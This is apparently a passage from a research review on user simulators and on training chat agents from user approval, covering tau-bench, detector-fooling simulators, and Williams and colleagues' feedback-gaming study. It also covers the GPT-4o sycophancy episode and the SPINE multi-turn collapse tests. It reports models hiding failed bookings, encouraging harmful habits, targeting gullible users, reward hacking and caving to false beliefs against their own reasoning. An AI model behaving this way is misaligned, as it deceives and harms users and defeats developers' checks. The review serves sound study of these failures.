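GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulated and real customers give it. The index is the average of the six parts.

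| Part of the index | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How they share information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Whole index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Simulators were too cooperative in several ways. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while a person might request help with a return and wait for the agent to ask for those details. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to blame the agent, while some simulators politely tried another approach. GPT-4o changed approach in 19.1% of its messages, more than twice as often as people did.

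This made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. An agent trained with such simulated customers would get little practice at finding out what a customer has left unsaid, or at recovering when an annoyed customer refuses to help.

The index has weaknesses as a target for simulator design. It compares average rates, so a simulator that behaved identically every time could score well if its behaviour matched the human average. Much of it relies on word lists, which can count an angry word as a reaction to an error when the agent made none. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some behaviours became more realistic, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

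The participants were also playing the role of customers from written instructions and had no ticket or refund at stake, so real customers may differ from simulators even more.

### What the ratings and the reward missed

Simulators that also rate the agent were too generous about how the conversation felt. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. On scales with three to five options, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. People often found the agent robotic. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded. Training on its ratings would therefore reward an agent for a conversational style that people like much less than GPT-5.1 does.

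Tau-bench's own reward avoids that bias because it checks the database, but it was almost unrelated to people's judgements. Customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were nearly the same for both rewards.

Some of this disagreement reflects flaws in the reward, which can mark a reasonable solution as a failure and doesn't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal. But customers can't see the database, so some may have been satisfied because the agent wrongly told them it had done what they asked, as agents sometimes did in Cao and colleagues' tests. Evaluation therefore needs both people's judgment of whether the conversation served them and a database check of whether the change took place.

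### Learning from real users, and its limits

The two large studies seem to conflict on fine-tuned simulators. Suh and colleagues trained their best assistant with one, while the four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored 46.9 to 67.2 on the index, below many prompted models. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat users, like Suh and colleagues' simulator. On tau-bench, it gave almost twice as many identifying details per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

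The difference probably comes from the tasks. WildChat contains open-ended chats, while tau-bench customers have to follow long, exact instructions. If a simulated customer forgets that she wants an exchange rather than a refund, the agent fails the database check even if it made no mistake. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, a simulator that drifted from its goal could still give the assistant useful practice with realistic messages. Suh and colleagues also expect their simulator to do poorly on tau-bench, and they suggest collecting human conversations for each kind of task.

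Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, measured this trade-off on WildChat goals. They counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the user's requirements, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying the instructions, and looked natural to at least one of three detectors. Suh and colleagues' simulator produced valid conversations only 14.1% of the time and conveyed about 61% of the requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed about 80%, but its messages passed as natural only 10.2% of the time. People produced valid conversations 80.2% of the time.

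Training with Suh and colleagues' simulator produced the assistant that people preferred, despite the simulator's weak score. A simulator can evidently be useful for training before it is good enough to stand in for users in a test. A fair test needs every requirement to come up in the conversation, while training needs a realistic range of situations.

### Training a simulator to be realistic

Gul and colleagues started from a model that imitates users and trained it further by reinforcement learning. Their reward for a simulated conversation is

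*r* = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the conversation has a basic fault and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of requirements the simulator conveys, and termination rewards it for ending the conversation once it has conveyed them all. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the messages as written by a real user.

The simulator learned to fool a fixed detector within 75 training steps, reaching the maximum naturalness reward by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, so that it could learn to recognise each new way of fooling it.

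| How the simulator learned | Passes as natural | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Added reward, without naturalness | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Added reward, naturalness from an LLM judge's rating | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Added reward, naturalness from a fixed detector | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Added reward, naturalness from a retrained detector | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 100% | 80.2% |

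Using a poor naturalness reward worked worse than using none. The simulator learned to exploit flaws in its judge, much as an assistant would, so a developer who trains both needs to watch both for reward hacking.

The successful version, UserLM-2.0, is also less natural than its pass rate suggests, because fooling any one of the three detectors is enough to pass. The strictest detector, trained to recognise one simulator at a time, gave its messages an average probability of being real of 25.3% after imitation and 9.4% after reinforcement learning, compared with 96.4% for real users. UserLM-2.0 gained its large lead in valid conversations mainly by staying on task, but it did worse as goals gained requirements. With one requirement, 91% of its conversations were valid. With seven, only 13% were, compared with 82% for real users.

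Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used an LLM judge but showed it a real message each time. Given a person's earlier messages, the judge compares the simulator's next message with the one that person actually wrote, and scores them from 1 (the real one is clearly human) to 7 (the simulated one seems to be). A score of 4 means that it can't tell. The reward is

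*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

With the cap at 5, a score of 7 gets the same reward as a 5. In early experiments, the judge rated some generated messages as more human than real ones, which Wang and colleagues regard as a sign of reward hacking. But a 5 still gets a higher reward than a 4, so the cap leaves some incentive to go beyond being indistinguishable from real messages.

The study asked 360 people to pick out the real message. In chat conversations, they chose the simulator's message 57% of the time, where perfect imitation would score 50%. This may be a mild case of the same problem, or the simulator may write what people expect users to write. The version trained by imitation alone already scored 49%. These tests covered one message at a time, but a simulator can write convincing single messages and still reveal its whole goal too soon.

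### MIMESIS and the agents it trains

Neither of those projects focused on what a realistic simulator does for the model that trains with it. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained both. Their simulator, with 4 or 9 billion parameters, learns in three stages:

1. It imitates users' messages in recorded conversations.
2. It learns to write a private thought before each message, from a dataset in which users reported why they wrote something and how they reacted to the assistant's reply.
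3. It trains by reinforcement learning on many simulation tasks, including one that rewards 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as keeping a criterion to oneself, gradually changing the requirements, or not answering a clarifying question.

The third stage addresses the restaurant problem. A simulated user who sometimes dodges "Anything else I should know?" forces the assistant to ask a better question. The reward for such behaviour also depends on whether it fits the situation, because a user who is always difficult is as unrealistic as one who always helps.

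Phan and colleagues then froze the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS simulator and used GRPO to train one agent with it and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents in eight environments, three of which were new to the agents, with nine simulators that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.46 to 4.55 points, and averaged 29.54 compared with 26.10 for the other agent.

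They also used the simulator's private thoughts to guide the agent. After a conversation, a coaching model reads each reply together with the simulated user's thought and next message, and writes a short note on how to improve the reply. A copy of the agent that can read the note then recalculates the probability of each word in the original reply. The weight that training gives to a word is

*g* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · Δ))

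where Δ is the change in the word's log-probability and β is a constant. If β is 1 and the note raises a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the weight is 0.75; if it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, the weight is 0.25. Coaching raised the average score to 31.09, again with gains for all nine simulators. It also makes the agent depend more heavily on the simulator, because the thoughts are the simulator's inventions and not evidence of what a person would think.

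The agent succeeded with nine unfamiliar simulators, so it probably didn't just learn MIMESIS's habits, but no people took part in this comparison. Training with Suh and colleagues' role-player also produced gains with an unfamiliar simulator, but people didn't notice those gains. The MIMESIS experiment also didn't include an agent trained with a simulator that only imitates users, so we can't tell whether the thoughts and the 13 behaviours help beyond plain imitation.

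Phan and colleagues compare simulators with people on tau-bench. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer, and they report that it succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users. Zhou and colleagues' earlier study reports the same 63.6% for GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from that study, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers.

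### More variety, and a final test with people

Developers who can't collect human conversations can vary the simulator instead. The easiest way is to raise its temperature, which helped in LOGIGEN. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several different models as users, varying their personas, and having them interrupt or make mistakes. But variety helps only if it covers what people do. An assistant trained with ten language models gets little practice with unclear requests if all ten state their requirements clearly. Suh and colleagues found that using personas worked much less well than learning from real messages.

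Learned simulators imitate users' responses to the assistants in the training data, but the assistant changes as it trains and may start conversations unlike any in that data. The simulator's responses then become less reliable, and the assistant can exploit them. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing for only a few turns. This limits how far errors can build up, but a question whose benefit comes later may earn no credit, as with CollabLLM's short window. The alternative is to collect new conversations between people and the updated assistant and retrain the simulator on them, which brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

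Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to see whether the ranking holds. The test with people has to be large enough to detect the differences between agents. With at least 90 people for each pair of assistants, Suh and colleagues could measure a win rate to within about 4 percentage points, so they could detect a preference of 58% but not one of 53%. Halving that margin would take about four times as many people.

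## What happens when the user's approval is the reward?

A developer can avoid the errors of simulated users by training on the reactions of real ones. If the logs contain thousands of replies to "Anything else I should know?", the developer doesn't have to guess how people answer it.

### Learning from what users write back

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that users are a better source of training data than paid annotators. Annotators judge isolated replies by general standards, while users react to replies they needed, based on their own tastes and changing goals. Users also give feedback often. In WildChat, 26.5% of user messages tried a request again and gave some feedback on the last reply, such as a correction or an added detail. After the fifth turn, 83% did. Only 1.25% of all messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

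Jin and colleagues turn these conversations into preference pairs in two ways. In the first, when a user criticises a reply, the model uses the user's message to rewrite it, and DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The rewrite can use everything in the message, whereas FACA reduced such a message to +1, 0 or −1. In the second, the model writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model ranks them using a summary of what that user has liked. The highest- and lowest-ranked replies form the pair.

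They trained Llama 3.1 8B both ways and tested it on 100 users' later conversations. OpenAI's o3, acting as each user, compared the new replies with ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training | Wins against the original replies |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released Llama | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the user's tastes | 47.9% |
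| Rewards that include the user's tastes | 51.3% |

Feedback and personal tastes both helped, but about 70% of the gain from rewrites came without any feedback. Ten people also compared the two personalised models' replies with untrained Llama's, and preferred the personalised replies 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. These comparisons don't show how much the users' feedback added.

The feedback was also too noisy to use directly. When Jin and colleagues didn't filter the rewrites with a reward model, the gain on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. They had replaced ChatGPT's replies in the conversations with new ones from Llama, so a user's complaint may not fit the reply that the model rewrites.

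In this experiment, users supplied corrections, and a reward model's scores determined which responses counted as better. The conversations were already over, so the model in training couldn't influence the people in them. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but such a model could also learn to change how those users react.

### Rewarding conversations that continue

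Companies had already used people's behaviour as a reward. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a certain number of messages after it, and trained a small reward model to predict the label. They didn't retrain the chatbot, but had it write several replies each time and showed the user the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%.

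People may want longer conversations with an entertainment app. But rewarding length is the opposite of the per-turn penalty in older booking systems, and a restaurant assistant could increase its reward by asking for the party size twice.

Meta optimised engagement on a larger scale for its characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on their measure of depth. But the main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because data on users' behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Nie and colleagues also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but ended up using those predictions only to select training examples. The engagement figures in both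 studies measure how much people used the chatbots, not whether they benefited.

### Where approval and benefit come apart

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why users approve of replies that harm them. People like to have their views confirmed. They often give feedback before the consequences appear, and they can't see everything the model did. Some may reward harmful replies on purpose.

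To find out what a model learns from such feedback, they trained Llama 3 8B in four simulated settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | An urge to gamble, steal, drink or the like | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, event or restaurant | To hide that the booking had failed |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
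| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

Training repeated a short loop:

1. The model replies to users in situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 128,000 different openings across the four settings.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten ratings, weighted by the probability that the simulated user gives to each.
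3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) makes the first group of replies more likely and the second less likely. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message, so it suits the feedback that users actually give.
5. The updated model holds new conversations, and the loop continues until the reward stops rising.

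The original Llama had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned the harmful behaviour in the table, and further training made that behaviour more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to hide it.

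In the booking setting, the assistant could see that the booking tool had returned an error, but the user couldn't. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to ask for more details as if nothing had happened. A judge that counted grounding acts might have credited the requests for details as collaboration. A check of the booking record would have rewarded neither the lie nor an honest report, since the booking failed in both cases.

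### Two users in a hundred

In these first experiments, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. Williams and colleagues considered that least realistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. They therefore mixed two kinds of user. Those whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those described as independent rewarded good advice.

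Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. To illustrate with invented ratings, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the highest ratings by encouraging gameable users and giving everyone else good advice.

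| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Advises everyone well | 7.92 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 8.02 |

The third policy has the highest average rating, so a model that can distinguish the users is rewarded for treating them differently. Its average is only 0.10 higher than that of giving everyone good advice, so a developer who watched the average rating would hardly notice the change.

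In follow-up experiments where half of the users were gameable, the model learned to target them just as well from an arbitrary sign, such as a liking for red instead of blue, as from a statement that they were gullible. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Collaborative training is meant to teach a model to learn what a user wants through conversation, and here the model used that ability to find users it could exploit.

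### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when up to 75% of the training data came from the safety sets. The benchmarks were also poor at detecting that behaviour. Models trained on gameable feedback often scored no worse than the original Llama on public tests of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth) and toxic language. With 2% gameable users, the models' scores did not differ from the original's.

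Second, they had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They based the vetoes on a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the vetoed replies as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, vetoes removed most of the bad examples, yet the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

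In the booking setting, vetoes could stop the model from claiming success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. GPT-4o-mini missed many of these subtler replies, even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. A user would also find such replies harder to recognise than a reservation that doesn't exist.

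Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, users who take up the harmful activity have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. Language models supplied all of the feedback, and GPT-4o-mini measured most of the harm. The researchers wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They argue that the 2% result makes their other findings more plausible, because only a few real users need to give feedback like this. That is fair, though a real user's background would predict their feedback less reliably than it did in the simulation. For evidence from people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead the annotators about facts and code.

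The conversations were also short, with one or two replies from the model. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The study therefore shows that training on user feedback can cause harm, but not whether rewarding longer conversations increases that harm.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem.

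Before the release, a small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's standard pre-release checks measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

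The test could not have been an independent check of the new reward, because its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well when other users rate it.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. The account fits what Williams and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy. Still, it shows that a poor mixture of rewards can get through a large company's tests. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even if its A/B tests look good.

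### Giving way after many turns

Newer models still give in to users, and short tests underestimate how often. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who holds a false belief and answers each of the tested model's replies with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The tested model "collapses" when it states the user's false belief as a general truth. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false about the world, and the other half relied on a stereotype.

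| Model | False facts: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Lack of knowledge explains few of these collapses. A first reply without the right answer also counts as a collapse, but this happened on only 2 to 8 of the 100 questions about false facts, depending on the model, and on none of the questions about stereotypes. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. For example, DeepSeek correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars, but at turn 12 it agreed with a user who insisted that the lights weigh the cars. Its reasoning described agreement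 as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

The test is harsher than ordinary use. Its simulated user may never concede a point, while conversations in WildChat average only 2.54 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100.

The results also don't show that training on approval caused the collapses. Tang and colleagues compared three versions of the small open model Olmo 3. The two versions with chat training collapsed in 44% and 62% of conversations about stereotypes, and the version without it collapsed in 8%. But that version gave repetitive replies and hardly engaged with the user, so it may have had fewer chances to give in.

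*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found a similar shift on matters of opinion. Over five turns with a simulated user who held a firm view, models that had not shared the view at the start adopted it in 44.0% of conversations. This figure is harder to interpret than a model abandoning a correct factual answer, because changing one's mind on a question of opinion can be reasonable. Whether or not the change was reasonable, a user who had just won the argument would probably give a rating that rewarded the model for giving way.

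### Asking again after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for approval later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways to value a conversation after which the user makes a decision:

foresight value = Σₛ *b*(*s*) · *U*(*s*)

hindsight value = Σₛ *w*(*s*) · *U*(*s*)

In this simplified version, *s* is a possible state of the world and *U*(*s*) is how well the user's decision turns out in that state. After the conversation, the user assigns that state a probability of *b*(*s*), and *w*(*s*) is its probability according to a separate simulation. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by changing what the user believes.

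Suppose a restaurant has a 30% chance of being safe for a coeliac guest, and booking it is worth 1 if it is safe and −1 if it isn't. If the assistant says it is safe, the user may become 95% sure and book. The foresight value, which is what the user expects when booking, is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value, which depends on whether the restaurant is actually safe, averages 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the user books nothing and both values are 0. The false claim therefore earns more than the honest answer when the reward is immediate approval, but less when the reward is based on hindsight.

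Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers who were choosing products, restaurants or courses. The assistant could see a table of each option's features, and the customer had to ask about them. After the customer decided, Llama 3.1 70B simulated the outcome and then judged which of two assistants had given better service. They trained some models on these judgements and others on judgements made before the outcome was known. Satisfaction rose during training in both cases, but the real value of the customers' decisions rose only with the judgements made after the outcome, and fell with the earlier ones.

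They then recruited 200 people to shop for products with a set requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback, and half used a model trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Each participant's outcome was scored 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and otherwise up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product.

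| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to choose the model that left people much better off, just as OpenAI's A/B test did not reveal the problem with GPT-4o. The study was simple, however. Participants could ask only about the feature and the price, and the models gave prewritten answers.

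Liang and colleagues point out that the simulation can contain errors without giving the assistant an incentive to mislead people, as long as the assistant's words can't influence it. If the simulator reads "the kitchen cooks without gluten" and treats it as true, the simulated dinner goes well and the assistant is rewarded for lying. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt prevents this, but the simulator then needs its own source of facts. A table of product features works for televisions, but no such table shows whether a kitchen will be careful on Friday. A simulator that is wrong about kitchens will still teach the assistant to give bad advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

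Training with hindsight also does less to reduce sycophancy than to reduce false claims. On a general benchmark, it raised the average score for avoiding invented information from 0.44 to 0.50, but lowered sycophancy only from 68.5% to 66.7%. This may be because people who enjoy hearing that their political views are right enjoy it just as much a week later.

For a restaurant booking, the developer could skip the simulation and ask the user on Saturday how the dinner went. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, promised something similar, with much more weight on long-term satisfaction. This feedback comes only from users who reply, and only after they have eaten, so the assistant's claim about gluten still has to be checked against the restaurant's own information before Friday.
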